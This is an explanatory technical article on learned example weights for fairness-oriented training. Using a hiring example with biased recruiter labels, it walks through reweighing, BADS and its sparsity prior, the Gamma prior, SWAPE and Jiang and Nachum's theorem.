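# Learned Example Weights with a Sparsity Prior in Fairness-Oriented Training

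## Weighted training, biased labels and measures of group disparity

Instance weighting is a machine learning technique that lets some training examples count more than others. It multiplies each example's contribution to the quantity that training minimises by a number called the instance weight. Practitioners use it when they have reason to distrust part of their data. For example, people usually assign the labels in hiring, lending and medical records, and a model that fits those labels closely reproduces the mistakes and prejudices of the people who assigned them.

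Some methods compute example weights from a formula before training starts, while others learn them along with the model. *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a learned version called BADS (Bayesian Data Point Selection). It gives each training example a weight and uses a penalty, the sparsity prior, to keep the average weight near a preset level. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted BADS to fairness between demographic groups under the name Fair-BADS. Both methods build on older, simpler ideas, which a hiring example illustrates.

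### Ordinary training and the weighted loss

Suppose a company wants a model that shortlists job applicants. It has records on 100 past applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group B. Each record contains features, such as education and work experience, and a recruiter's label of "suitable" or "unsuitable". The model takes the features and returns a probability that the applicant is suitable. Its loss on a record measures how badly that probability fits the label. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the recorded label.

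Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), searches for the model with the lowest average loss over all N records:

average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N) / N

The weighted loss puts an instance weight w in front of each term:

weighted loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + w_N × loss_N

If every weight equals 1, the weighted sum of losses is N times the average loss, so the same model minimises both. A weight of 0 removes a record, and a weight of 2 has the same effect as including it twice.

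In each of many small training steps, the algorithm calculates the change to the model's parameters that would lower each record's loss, adds up these changes and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The weight multiplies a record's term in that sum just as it multiplies the loss. With cross-entropy, a record's pull on the model's score for that applicant is the distance between the predicted probability and the label, where "suitable" is 1 and "unsuitable" is 0.

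| Applicant | Recorded label | Predicted probability of "suitable" | Loss | Pull | Weight | Weighted loss | Weighted pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | suitable | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 up | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 up |
| Ben | unsuitable | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.2 down | 1 | 0.22 | 0.2 down |
| Carla | unsuitable | 0.8 | 1.61 | 0.8 down | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.08 down |

Carla is well qualified, and the recruiter's label for her is wrong. Under equal weights, her record accounts for 83% of the total loss on the three records, and its gradient is four times as large as Ben's. A weight of 0.1 cuts her share of the loss to 33% and makes her gradient smaller than Ana's, but it doesn't correct her label.

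### Wrong labels and missing people

Suppose 30 of the 50 applicants in each group were actually suitable. The file can be wrong about them in several ways, which require different repairs.

A recruiter who mislabels one applicant in ten, regardless of group, produces label noise. If each group has 30 suitable applicants and 20 unsuitable ones, three of the suitable and two of the unsuitable get the wrong label, so 29 people in each group are recorded as suitable. Some individual records are wrong, but the groups still have equal numbers recorded as suitable. Usage of the term varies, and *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) counts errors that depend on group membership as one category of label noise.

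Those errors are more narrowly called label bias. Zhang and colleagues describe a qualified person who receives a negative label through prejudice, with a probability that varies by group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, model label bias as one-sided, so that each truly positive member of the disadvantaged group has a fixed chance of being labeled negative. Their example is a résumé-scoring system that learns from a biased hiring manager's old scores. If the company's recruiters marked 20 of group B's 30 suitable applicants as unsuitable, the file would show 30 suitable people in group A and 10 in group B.

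Ordinary training can turn this partial distortion into a total one. Suppose the features cleanly separate suitable from unsuitable applicants and also reveal each applicant's group. Of group B's 30 suitable applicants, 20 are labeled "unsuitable" and 10 "suitable", and nothing in the features distinguishes the 20 from the 10. The rule with the fewest errors on the recorded labels therefore rejects all 30. Blum and Stangl describe the same tipping point, which comes when negative labels outnumber positive ones in a region where applicants should be accepted. The best fit to the biased data then rejects everyone in that region.

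Deleting the group column from the training data does not reliably reduce disparity in a model's predictions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on US census data to predict high income. The gap between men and women in its positive predictions was 16.5 percentage points with the sex attribute and 16.7 without it, because other attributes carry much the same information. On Dutch census data, deleting the attribute roughly halved the gap, from 34.9 points to 17.9.

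Under-representation means that members of a group are missing from the file. If the company lost four-fifths of group B's records at random, 6 suitable and 4 unsuitable applicants would remain, and the share who are suitable would still be 60%. Blum and Stangl study a more damaging form in which only positives are missing. If a third of group B's suitable applicants remained, the file would contain 10 suitable and 20 unsuitable people from the group, and the suitable share would fall to 33% even though every remaining label is correct.

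When a group has too few examples, collecting more data from the same source helps, and so does giving its members extra weight. More data doesn't fix label bias, though, because the same recruiters would add the same errors. Random errors can be reduced by discounting or correcting doubtful labels wherever they occur, but a correction for label bias has to account for which group the errors affect. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) showed analytically that imposing parity between groups while ignoring group-dependent error rates can lower both a model's accuracy and its fairness.

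### Measuring the disparity

To see how a model treats the two groups, the company tests it on 100 new applicants whose true suitability it knows, for example from a trial period open to all of them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 |
| Truly suitable | 30 | 30 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 27 | 15 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 3 | 1 |
| Shortlisted in total | 30 (60%) | 16 (32%) |
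| Share of suitable applicants found | 90% | 50% |
| Correct decisions | 44 (88%) | 34 (68%) |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, here 60% minus 32%, or 28 percentage points. It does not depend on true suitability. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) consider it especially useful where reliable ground truth is hard to obtain, as in employment and credit. It is misleading where groups really differ. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) give the example of breast cancer, which is more common in women than in men.

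The equal opportunity gap, which goes back to Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of suitable applicants whom the model accepts. Here it is 90% minus 50%, or 40 points. The false negative rates, the shares of suitable applicants whom the model rejects, are 10% and 50%, so they also differ by 40 points. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) notes that equalising one rate is equivalent to equalising the other. The measure takes people's qualifications as given, and *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) reports the objection that this overlooks how discrimination by race or gender has already affected their prospects.

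Worst-group accuracy is the share of correct decisions in the group where the model does worst. Here it is 68%, compared with 78% for all 100 applicants. Some studies define groups by true label as well as membership. The worst group would then be the suitable members of group B, with 50% accuracy.

These measures can give different results. If only 20 of group B's 50 applicants were suitable, a perfect model would have no equal opportunity gap but a demographic parity gap of 20 points. A model that rejects everyone in the table has no gap of either kind, and its failure shows only in its accuracy, which is 40% in each group. The equal opportunity gap also depends on accurate labels. If recruiters had wrongly marked the 15 suitable applicants whom the model missed in group B as unsuitable, the model would appear to have found 15 out of 15, and group B would seem better served than group A.

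Ceccon and colleagues avoided that problem by altering only the training data and testing on unaltered data. On Adult, the same US census income data, a logistic regression had an equal opportunity gap between men and women of 0.08. Flipping 20% of the women's positive labels to negative raised the gap to 0.21. Removing 80% of the women raised it only to 0.09, and removing all of them raised it to 0.21. For a model that reads chest X-rays, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.09 with 20% of the positive labels flipped, and to 0.48 with all of them flipped. Label bias widened the gap much less where the other features revealed little about group membership. On Folktables, an employment dataset, flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group moved the gap from 0.05 to 0.09, a change that was not statistically significant. The team removed people at random, so the comparison does not show how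 harmful it is to lose only a group's positive examples.

### Kamiran and Calders's reweighing

The oldest weighting method for fairness needs only a count of the training data. Kamiran and Calders give everyone who shares a group and a label the same weight:

weight = expected share of the group-label pair / observed share of the pair

The expected share is the share the pair would have if group and label were independent, which is the group's share of the data times the label's share. In the company's file, group B makes up 50% of applicants, and 40% of all applicants are labeled "suitable". If group and label were independent, 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of applicants would be in group B and labeled "suitable". The actual share is 10%, so the pair's weight is 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.

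| Group and label | People | Observed share | Expected share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, suitable | 30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 20 |
| A, unsuitable | 20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 30 |
| B, suitable | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 20 |
| B, unsuitable | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 30 |

Each group now has a weighted count of 20 positives and 30 negatives. The gap between the groups' positive rates drops from 40 percentage points to zero, while the overall positive rate stays at 40%. The method targets demographic parity. It assumes, as *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) explains, that if labels are independent of group in the training data, predictions probably will be too. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the method works with any model that can incorporate weights, and the fairness toolkit AIF360 includes it. For models that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders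 resample the data in proportion to the weights.

In the hiring case, the weights lead the best-fitting rule to accept all 30 of group B's suitable applicants, because their 10 correct labels now total 20 and their 20 wrong ones total 15. But the margin is small. If the recruiters had mislabelled 25 of the 30, the correct labels would weigh 3.5 each and total 17.5, the wrong ones would weigh 0.72 each and total 18.1, and the rule would again reject all 30. Ionescu and colleagues also found in simulations that when the labels are correct and the groups truly differ, the formula can increase missed cases in the group with the higher rate.

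Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, gave a theoretical justification for using weights to correct for biased labels. They assume that the labeller is biased but aims at accuracy, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. Under that assumption, they prove that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a shift in the mix of applicants. Weighting also leaves people's labels unchanged. Jiang and Nachum say that changing them may be legally prohibited, because it can look like training on falsified data.

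### One weight per person

Kamiran and Calders's formula gives the same weight to everyone who shares a group and a label. In group B, the 20 suitable applicants whom the recruiters marked down get 0.75, as do the 20 who really were unsuitable. Group A's 30 suitable applicants drop to 0.67, even though their labels are right. The weights are also fixed before training begins. In *FAIR*, Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020) argue that weights chosen without regard to a model's architecture and loss function may be suboptimal for that model. Their method trains a separate neural network alongside the predictor to give each example a weight between 0 and 1.

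BADS and Fair-BADS likewise fit one weight per person during training, but they are guided by a reference set, a small trusted dataset that represents the data on which the model should do well. For the company, this could be a few dozen old applications that a careful panel reassessed without knowing anyone's group. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reference set's labels do not depend on group membership. They keep every weight between 0 and 1, so a weight can reduce a record's influence but not increase it. The model has to fit the reference set and the weighted records together. Xu and colleagues explain that once the model does well on the reference set, records with low loss gain weight relative to those with high loss. In principle, the 20 people whom the recruiters marked down can therefore end up with low weights, while the 20 unsuitable applicants keep their weight.

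## How sigmoid weights, the sparsity prior and the weighted loss work together

BADS treats the instance weights as unknowns, like the model's parameters, and uses Bayesian inference to infer the weights and parameters from the training data and the reference set. A prior is a probability distribution over the unknowns before some data are observed, and the likelihood is the probability of those data under each possible value of the unknowns. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution that takes the data into account. Xu and colleagues use one prior for the weights, another for the model, and a likelihood for the reference set.

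### The two priors and the reference set

The prior on the weights is the sparsity prior. If N is the number of training records and W is their total weight, w₁ + … + w_N, then

p(w) ∝ exp(−(W − βN)² / 2σ²)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is a bell curve over the total weight with its peak at βN. For the company's 100 records and β = 0.6, the peak is at 60, and with σ = 5 a total of 50 is 14% as probable. Only the total matters. Sixty records with weight 1 and forty with weight 0 are exactly as probable as a hundred records with weight 0.6, so any preference for particular records has to come from their losses.

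The prior on the model depends on the weighted training data. With θ for the model's parameters,

p(θ | w) ∝ p₀(θ) × exp(−(w₁ × loss₁ + … + w_N × loss_N))

Here p₀ is a bell curve centered on zero, which makes extreme parameter values less probable, and every loss depends on θ. Models with a lower weighted loss are more probable. With cross-entropy, exp(−loss) is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, and the weight is an exponent on that probability. For Carla, the well-qualified applicant with the wrong label, the model assigned the recorded label a probability of 0.2. At full weight, her record multiplies that model's prior probability by 0.2. At a weight of 0.1, it multiplies it by 0.2^0.1, or about 0.85, so her record only slightly lowers the probability of a model that assigns her recorded label a low probability.

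Reference records always count in full, and their likelihood is proportional to exp(−reference loss), where the reference loss is the sum over the whole reference set. The posterior is the product of the two priors and this likelihood. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum. As Xu and colleagues compute it, the most plausible combination of model and weights minimises

weighted training loss + reference loss + (W − βN)² / 2σ² + penalty on large parameters

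### Two noisy updates

Xu and colleagues explore the posterior with Langevin dynamics, a procedure that repeatedly takes a small step towards more probable values and adds random noise. With step size η, the updates are

θ ← θ − (η/2) × gradient of (weighted training loss + reference loss + parameter penalty) + √η × noise

wᵢ ← wᵢ + (η/2) × [(βN − W)/σ² − lossᵢ] + √η × noise

With noise of the right size, the procedure eventually samples each combination of model and weights roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Xu and colleagues prove this by adapting an existing theorem. In their experiments, however, they set the noise to 0.00001 and keep the last values instead of averaging over many. With so little noise, the procedure is close to ordinary gradient descent, so its behaviour depends mainly on where the sum above has its minimum.

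The reference loss appears in the first update but not the second. The reference set therefore affects the weights only by changing the model, which changes the losses on the training records, and those losses change the weights. This follows from Xu and colleagues' assumption that once the model is known, the reference set carries no further information about the weights.

Earlier methods use the reference loss directly to set example weights. *Don't Wait, Just Weight* (Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales, 2020), a forerunner of BADS that shares one of its authors, keeps a probability distribution for each example's weight. The method draws a weight from the distribution, takes a trial step with the model, measures the reference loss and traces that loss back through the step to the distribution. An example gains weight if learning from it lowers the reference loss, even when its own loss is high.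 This is a form of bilevel optimisation, in which an outer loop tunes the weights so that the model trained in the inner loop does well on the reference set. The extra computation made training three to six times slower than usual, before the team began discarding examples with low weights. BADS avoids this extra computation, but it can give a high-loss example more weight only after the model fits that example better or the prior pushes weights up more strongly.

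### One loss threshold for every example

A simple rule follows from the weight update, although Xu and colleagues do not state it. Hold the model fixed and ignore the noise. The weight of example i rises when the square bracket is positive, which means when

lossᵢ < (βN − W)/σ²

The right-hand side is the same for every example, so it acts as a single loss threshold. Weights rise for examples whose loss is below it and fall for examples whose loss is above it. As the total weight drops further below its target, βN, the threshold goes up and more examples gain weight. When the total reaches the target, the threshold is zero and every example with a positive loss starts to lose weight. The total therefore settles somewhat below βN.

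Take five examples with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5, and let β = 0.6, so that the target is 3. The weights that minimise the weighted loss plus the penalty depend on the prior width:

| Loss | Weight, σ² = 0.1 | Weight, σ² = 1 | Weight, σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total weight | 2.94 | 2.4 | 1 |
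| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, where σ² = 1, the total of 2.4 is 0.6 short of the target, and dividing by σ² gives a threshold of 0.6. That equals the third example's loss, so its weight stays constant. The weights of the two examples with smaller losses have risen to 1, and those of the two with larger losses have fallen to 0. With σ² = 10, the same shortfall would give a threshold of 0.06, which is below the smallest loss, 0.1. The threshold exceeds 0.1 only once the total drops below 2. The total settles at 1, where the threshold is 0.2 and only the first example is kept. When σ² is 30 or more, the threshold never exceeds 0.1, so all five weights go to zero.

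Unless several examples tie at the threshold, at most one weight is strictly between 0 and 1. For fixed losses, BADS therefore keeps the examples with the lowest losses and drops the rest, as trimmed-loss selection does directly. In BADS, however, the reference set helps determine the losses.

In the hiring file, which labels lose weight depends on the model's predictions. Group B has 30 suitable applicants with indistinguishable features, 10 labeled correctly and 20 incorrectly. A model that follows the recorded labels gives each of them a one-third probability of being suitable. The loss is then 1.10 on each correct label and 0.41 on each wrong one, so with a threshold between the two, the correct labels lose weight. If the reference set has raised the probability to 0.8, the losses are 0.22 and 1.61, and the wrong labels lose weight instead. The wrong labels have the larger loss whenever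 the probability is above one half. If every training weight starts at 0.5 and the model can fit these applicants freely, the correct labels have a total weight of 5 and the wrong ones 10. More than five such applicants with correct labels in the reference set would then raise the probability above one half. With fewer, the weight updates would strengthen the recruiters' bias.

### The sigmoid's flat ends

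The calculation so far lets a weight move freely until it hits 0 or 1. In practice each weight is the sigmoid of a learned variable u:

w = s(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

This S-shaped function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts u, and the effect on the weight depends on the slope of the curve, which equals w × (1 − w). The push on u is therefore

w × (1 − w) × (threshold − loss)

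The factor w × (1 − w) is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1 and about 0.001 at 0.001. It weakens the push when the weight is near 0 or 1, but never changes its direction.

Suppose the five examples start with u = 0, so each weight is 0.5 and the total is 2.5. With σ² = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and the example with loss 0.6 begins to lose weight. After one step of size 1, the weights are about 0.52, 0.51, 0.49, 0.46 and 0.38. The total is now 2.37 and the threshold is 0.63, so the same example begins to gain weight. Early changes in the weights are therefore a poor guide to their final values, even when the losses stay the same.

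Weights change more slowly as they approach zero. If an example's loss stays 1 above the threshold, its weight needs about 13 steps of that size to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, about 95 more to reach 0.01 and about another 900 to reach 0.001, and it never reaches zero. A real training run usually stops well before the weights reach the all-or-nothing solution in the table, so examples with intermediate weights keep some influence. The sigmoid's flat ends also make mistakes slow to undo. If the model is biased early on and drives a correctly labelled example's weight close to zero, that weight recovers slowly even after the model has improved.

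### Minibatches and the weight network

The sparsity prior needs the total weight of the whole training set, but neural networks learn from small random batches. Loading every weight at each step would take a lot of memory. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate the total as

W ≈ sum of the weights in the batch + (N − batch size) × running average

The running average covers the last 10 steps, so outdated weights drop out quickly. The gradient calculation treats this average as a constant, so the prior can adjust the weights of records in the current batch, while all other records contribute only through the average.

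Taken literally, the batch equations also weaken the prior. The loss term scales up each record in the batch by N divided by the batch size, to make up for the records outside the batch. The prior's push on those same records has no such factor. The threshold therefore shrinks to

(batch size / N) × (βN − W)/σ²

This follows from the published equations, but an implementation may differ. The effect can be large. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Xu and colleagues used 40,000 training images, batches of 120, β = 0.8 and σ = 2. The target total weight was 32,000. To hold the threshold at 0.6, the total must fall 2.4 short of this target under the whole-data formula and 800 short under the batch formula, for an average weight of 0.78 instead of 0.80.

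The learned variables are either free weights, with a separate u for each record, or the parameters of a weight network, a small neural network that takes a record and outputs its weight through a sigmoid. Xu and colleagues mostly use the network, with the main model's internal representation of each record as input. The network smooths the weights across similar records and can assign weights to new data without retraining. On the noisy photographs, free weights gave slightly higher accuracy than the network.

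With a weight network, the threshold rule holds only approximately. Each update to the network sums contributions from all records in the batch, so a record with a high loss can still gain weight because its neighbours have low losses. The network also needs inputs that distinguish the records it should weight differently. In group B, a network given only the features would have to assign the same weight to the 10 correctly labelled applicants and the 20 wrongly labelled ones. For the photographs, Xu and colleagues gave the network both the image and the label.

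### Why the weights vanish without a prior

Without the sparsity prior, the threshold disappears and the push on each weight is minus its loss. Losses are never negative, so no weight would rise. The weighted training loss is lowest, at zero, when every weight is zero, which leaves the model to learn from the reference set alone. In Xu and colleagues' first experiments, most weights drifted to zero, and they designed the sparsity prior to prevent this for some of them.

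Part of that downward pull comes from a term missing from the weight update. Xu and colleagues do not discuss it, but it emerges when their prior on the model is written out in full. The prior has to add up to 1 over all possible models, so the proportionality sign hides a division by

Z(w) = ∫ p₀(θ) × exp(−(w₁ × loss₁ + … + w_N × loss_N)) dθ

They note that the difficult normalising constant disappears when they differentiate the logarithm of the posterior. That is true of the posterior's overall constant, which contains neither θ nor w. Z(w) does not depend on θ either, so the model update is unaffected. It does depend on the weights, however, and the derivative of −log Z(w) with respect to wᵢ is the average loss on example i over models drawn from p(θ | w). The exact push on wᵢ is therefore

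(βN − W)/σ² + expected lossᵢ − lossᵢ

The expected loss is the loss the example would have if the model had learned from the weighted training data without the reference set. It is never negative, so leaving it out pushes every weight down. Leaving it out also removes a useful comparison with the current model's loss. In the exact version, an example gains weight, even without help from the sparsity prior, if the current model fits it better than expected from the weighted training data alone.

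The exact update and the BADS update can push a weight in opposite directions. Suppose only two models are possible, equally likely at first, and the training data consist of one record with weight 1. Its loss is 0.1 under the first model and 2 under the second. Training on the record makes the first model 87% probable, so the record's expected loss is 0.35. If the reference set favours the first model, the exact update, before the sparsity prior is applied, pushes the weight up by 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25. The BADS update pushes it down by 0.1, even though the record and the reference set favour the same model. If the reference set favours the second model, the exact update pushes the weight down by 1.65 and the BADS update pushes it down by 2.

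One could instead legitimately define the joint distribution of model and weights without Z(w), and the updates would then match the definition. But the prior on the weights would then be the sparsity prior multiplied by Z(w), which shrinks whenever a weight grows.

The same problem arises with the power prior, a statistical method that lets a new clinical trial borrow information from an old one. It raises the old trial's likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, which works like a single instance weight for the whole dataset. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) distinguishes the versions with and without the normalizing constant when the power is unknown. With the constant, the posterior is "doubly-intractable", and computing it exactly takes advanced sampling methods. This would be harder for BADS, because estimating the expected losses would require sampling models trained on the weighted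 data alone, and sampling them again every time the weights changed.

*Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) explains that without the constant, multiplying the old data's likelihood by an arbitrary positive number changes the results, although such a factor carries no information. BADS has the same weakness. Adding 1 to all five losses in the example doesn't change how the model trains at given weights, but with σ² = 1 it lowers the best total weight from 2.4 to 1.7. In the exact version, the added 1 would cancel because it would appear in both the loss and the expected loss.

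Restoring the constant also has drawbacks. According to *ANPP* (2024), the posterior for the power converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) examines two trials with equal standard errors and almost identical estimated effects, 0.16 and 0.15. The two trials are pooled practically as much as the method allows, yet the old data still get less than full weight. These results concern one power for a whole dataset, so they may not apply to separate weights for thousands of records.

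### What happens when σ and β change

Xu and colleagues varied both settings and recorded the weights. On the photographs, with half the labels wrong and β = 0.8, they started at σ = 0.5N, where the weight network gave mislabelled images higher weights than correctly labelled ones. At 0.05N, the two groups had similar weights. The correctly labelled images got clearly higher weights only at 0.00005N or below.

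The threshold rule only partly explains why a wide prior does badly. At σ = 0.5N, or 20,000, the threshold is at most 32,000 / 20,000² = 0.00008. Nearly every loss is higher than that, so almost all weights should fall towards zero, yet Xu and colleagues report this collapse only "occasionally". The rule also does not predict the reversal, because mislabelled images normally have higher losses and their weights should fall faster. The weight network may be responsible, since it moves the weights of many images at once, but no experiment isolates the cause.

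An experiment tested different values of β on WebNLG, a dataset for turning structured facts into short texts. The training data covered artists and cities, while the reference and test sets covered athletes, politicians and astronauts. Texts about artists share more vocabulary with the test set than texts about cities do, so they should have received higher weights. At β = 0.8, the city texts received higher weights instead. The weights were about equal at 0.2, and the artist texts had much higher weights at 0.05.

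Under the threshold rule, changing β could not cause such a reversal if the losses were fixed. It moves the threshold for all examples at once, and an example with a lower loss never gets less weight than one with a higher loss. But the losses change as the model learns from the weighted data. At β = 0.8 the training texts have up to sixteen times as much influence on the model as at 0.05, and the reference set has correspondingly less. If texts about cities are easier to learn, they would then have the lower losses. Xu and colleagues do not report losses by domain, so this explanation is untested.

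These results favour a β close to the share of useful data. The handwritten digit experiment fits that pattern. Its training set had 4,975 nines and 25 fours, and Xu and colleagues set β = 0.005, which gives a target of 25. A high β produced wrong weights there too, and accuracy fell significantly on both digits and texts.

The noisy photographs needed the opposite adjustment, a higher β than the threshold rule suggests. Half of the labels were wrong, so the rule gives β = 0.5, but Xu and colleagues used 0.8. They found that lower values led to wrong weights, although the model's accuracy suffered less than in the other two experiments. They explain that when many labels are wrong, losses stay high throughout training and push all weights towards zero. A high β and a small σ counteract this. Here β no longer describes the share of good data. If the average weight reached 0.8, the mislabelled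 half would have an average weight of at least 0.6, even if every correct image had a weight of 1.

For the photographs, Xu and colleagues also limited the damage from those images by multiplying the weighted training loss by 0.1 in the model update. They left the loss unchanged in the weight update. The training images then counted as at most 0.1 × 32,000 = 3,200 full examples in the model update, compared with 10,000 clean images in the reference set. This prevented the wrong labels from dominating the model, while the sparsity prior kept the weights from collapsing.

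A user who does not know how much of the data is wrong has to find these settings by trial and error. Xu and colleagues list this tuning as a limitation. They suggest treating β as another unknown with its own prior but leave that for future work.

### Other ways to keep weights from vanishing

Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2017) proposed an earlier Bayesian method in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*. It also raises each example's likelihood to the power of its weight, but it has no reference set. They consider three priors. The first is a Beta distribution on each weight, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The second is a scaled Dirichlet distribution, which fixes the total weight at N, so some weights can exceed 1 while others shrink. The third, used only for theoretical analysis, is a Gamma distribution on each weight, which has no upper limit.

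With suitable settings, the Beta and Gamma priors contain a multiple of log w, which Wang and colleagues describe as the price of shrinking a weight. The logarithm plunges without limit as a weight approaches zero, so complete removal is infinitely costly. For a Gamma prior with parameters a and b, the most probable weight is

w = (a − 1) / (b + loss)

for a greater than 1. The weight declines smoothly as the loss grows, and it depends on no other example's weight. Their joint distribution has a single overall normalising constant, with no separate factor for each set of weights, so it leaves out the same kind of term as BADS. The logarithm still keeps the weights above zero.

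One simulation used 100 waiting times on a computer network. Three quarters came from a process with an average of 5, and the rest came from network failures with an average of 50. The ordinary model estimated an average of about 18. The reweighted model estimated 5 and gave the failures weights close to zero.

In another simulation, colour blindness depended strongly on family history for men and hardly at all for women, but the data did not record sex. As the share of women rose to 40%, the ordinary model's estimate moved away from the value for men, while the reweighted model's estimate stayed close to it. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because the model focuses on the dominant group, but it would be a failure if the company wanted a model that works for both groups.

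In *A Nonconvex Framework for Joint Sparse Sample Weighting and Parameter Estimation*, Nojavan, Moon and Ahn (2026) point out that an ordinary sparsity penalty rewards zeros, so giving every example zero weight would be a trivial solution. Their method, SWAPE, instead penalises each weight for departing from 1. In their classification experiment, the penalty is γ × |1 − w|, where γ is a constant. Removing an example avoids its loss but adds a penalty of γ, so the method removes examples with a loss above γ and keeps the rest. This threshold is fixed, whereas the threshold in BADS moves with the total weight.

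The weight update adds (γ − loss)/c to the weight, where c controls the step size, and clips the result to between 0 and 1, so it needs no sigmoid. With γ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, an example with a loss of 1.2 drops from a weight of 1 to exactly 0 in one update, and an example with a loss of 0.6 takes five.

The five losses used earlier show how the methods differ. The BADS column uses β = 0.6 and σ² = 1, the Gamma column uses a = 2 and b = 1, and the SWAPE column uses γ = 0.5.

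| Loss | BADS | Gamma prior | SWAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

If every loss goes up by 1, as it might on a harder task, BADS still assigns a total weight of 1.7. The Gamma weights range from 0.48 down to 0.22. SWAPE drops all five examples because every loss now exceeds γ. The total in BADS protects against a general rise in losses, but the user must guess how much of the data deserves weight. SWAPE requires no such guess and can keep every example if the data are clean, provided γ suits the scale of the losses. Nojavan and colleagues choose γ by cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and checks accuracy on the rest.

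SWAPE was tested on 500 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, with some labels flipped at random and results averaged over 200 runs. With a quarter of the labels flipped, an ordinary neural network reached 81.5% accuracy on clean test data, while SWAPE reached 90.8% and kept 74% of the points. With 45% flipped, the ordinary network reached 57.7% and SWAPE 63.8%, and SWAPE kept 65% of the points although only 55% had correct labels.

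Early stopping gave most of the same benefit without any weights. With it, the ordinary network reached 89.2% with a quarter of the labels flipped and 63.2% with 45% flipped. Combining SWAPE with early stopping gave no further benefit, because training ended before the weights moved from their starting value of 1, so the method kept all the data. In a separate regression test on uncontaminated data, SWAPE discarded about half the observations, and its prediction error was about 1% higher than that of ordinary least squares.

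## The case for learning weights from a fair reference set

Supporters of learned weights want to correct a disparity at its source. If recruiters marked suitable applicants in group B as unsuitable, a model that fits their labels will reject similar applicants. Giving the wrong labels less weight removes the cause of those rejections.

The main alternative is to train on the recorded labels and require the model to treat the groups alike. Blum and Stangl show that this can rule out the right model when the requirement is equalized odds, meaning equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across groups. In the hiring file, a perfect rule accepts all 30 of group B's suitable applicants, but 20 of them are labeled "unsuitable". Measured against the recorded labels, the rule has a false positive rate of 50% in group B (20 of 40) and zero in group A, so it violates equalized odds.

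Weighting does not have this problem. Blum and Stangl multiply the weight of group B's positive labels until the ratio of positives to negatives matches group A's. In the file the ratios are 30 to 20 for group A and 10 to 40 for group B, so the factor is 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. The 10 correct labels then weigh 60 against 20 for the wrong ones, and the best-fitting rule accepts all 30 applicants. If the recruiters had mislabelled 25 of the 30, the factor would be 13.5 and the correct labels would still outweigh the wrong ones, by 67.5 to 25. Kamiran and Calders's weights fail in that case. Blum and Stangl prove that, under certain conditions on the amount of bias, their weighting recovers the best classifier for the true labels. An equal opportunity constraint does too. The factor makes sense only if the groups truly have the same share of suitable people.

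Weights that depend only on group and label do not always work well. In simulations with increasing amounts of injected bias, *How to be fair?* (2024) found that standard reweighing corrected for selection bias, where the wrong mix of people enters the data, but not for label bias. Learned weights could be more precise by identifying the individual labels that are wrong.

### Jiang and Nachum's theorem

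The strongest theoretical support for weighting comes from Jiang and Nachum. Their theorem describes each applicant by two probabilities rather than a single label. The true probability is the chance that the applicant is suitable, and the recorded probability is the chance that the biased labeller writes "suitable".

They make two assumptions. The first is that the true probabilities satisfy the chosen fairness criterion, which for demographic parity means that the groups have equal rates of truly suitable people. The second is that the recorded probabilities violate the criterion by some fixed amount and are otherwise as close to the true ones as possible. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over all applicants. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

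This closeness requirement determines the form of the bias:

recorded probability of label y ∝ true probability of y × exp(−λ × c(x, y))

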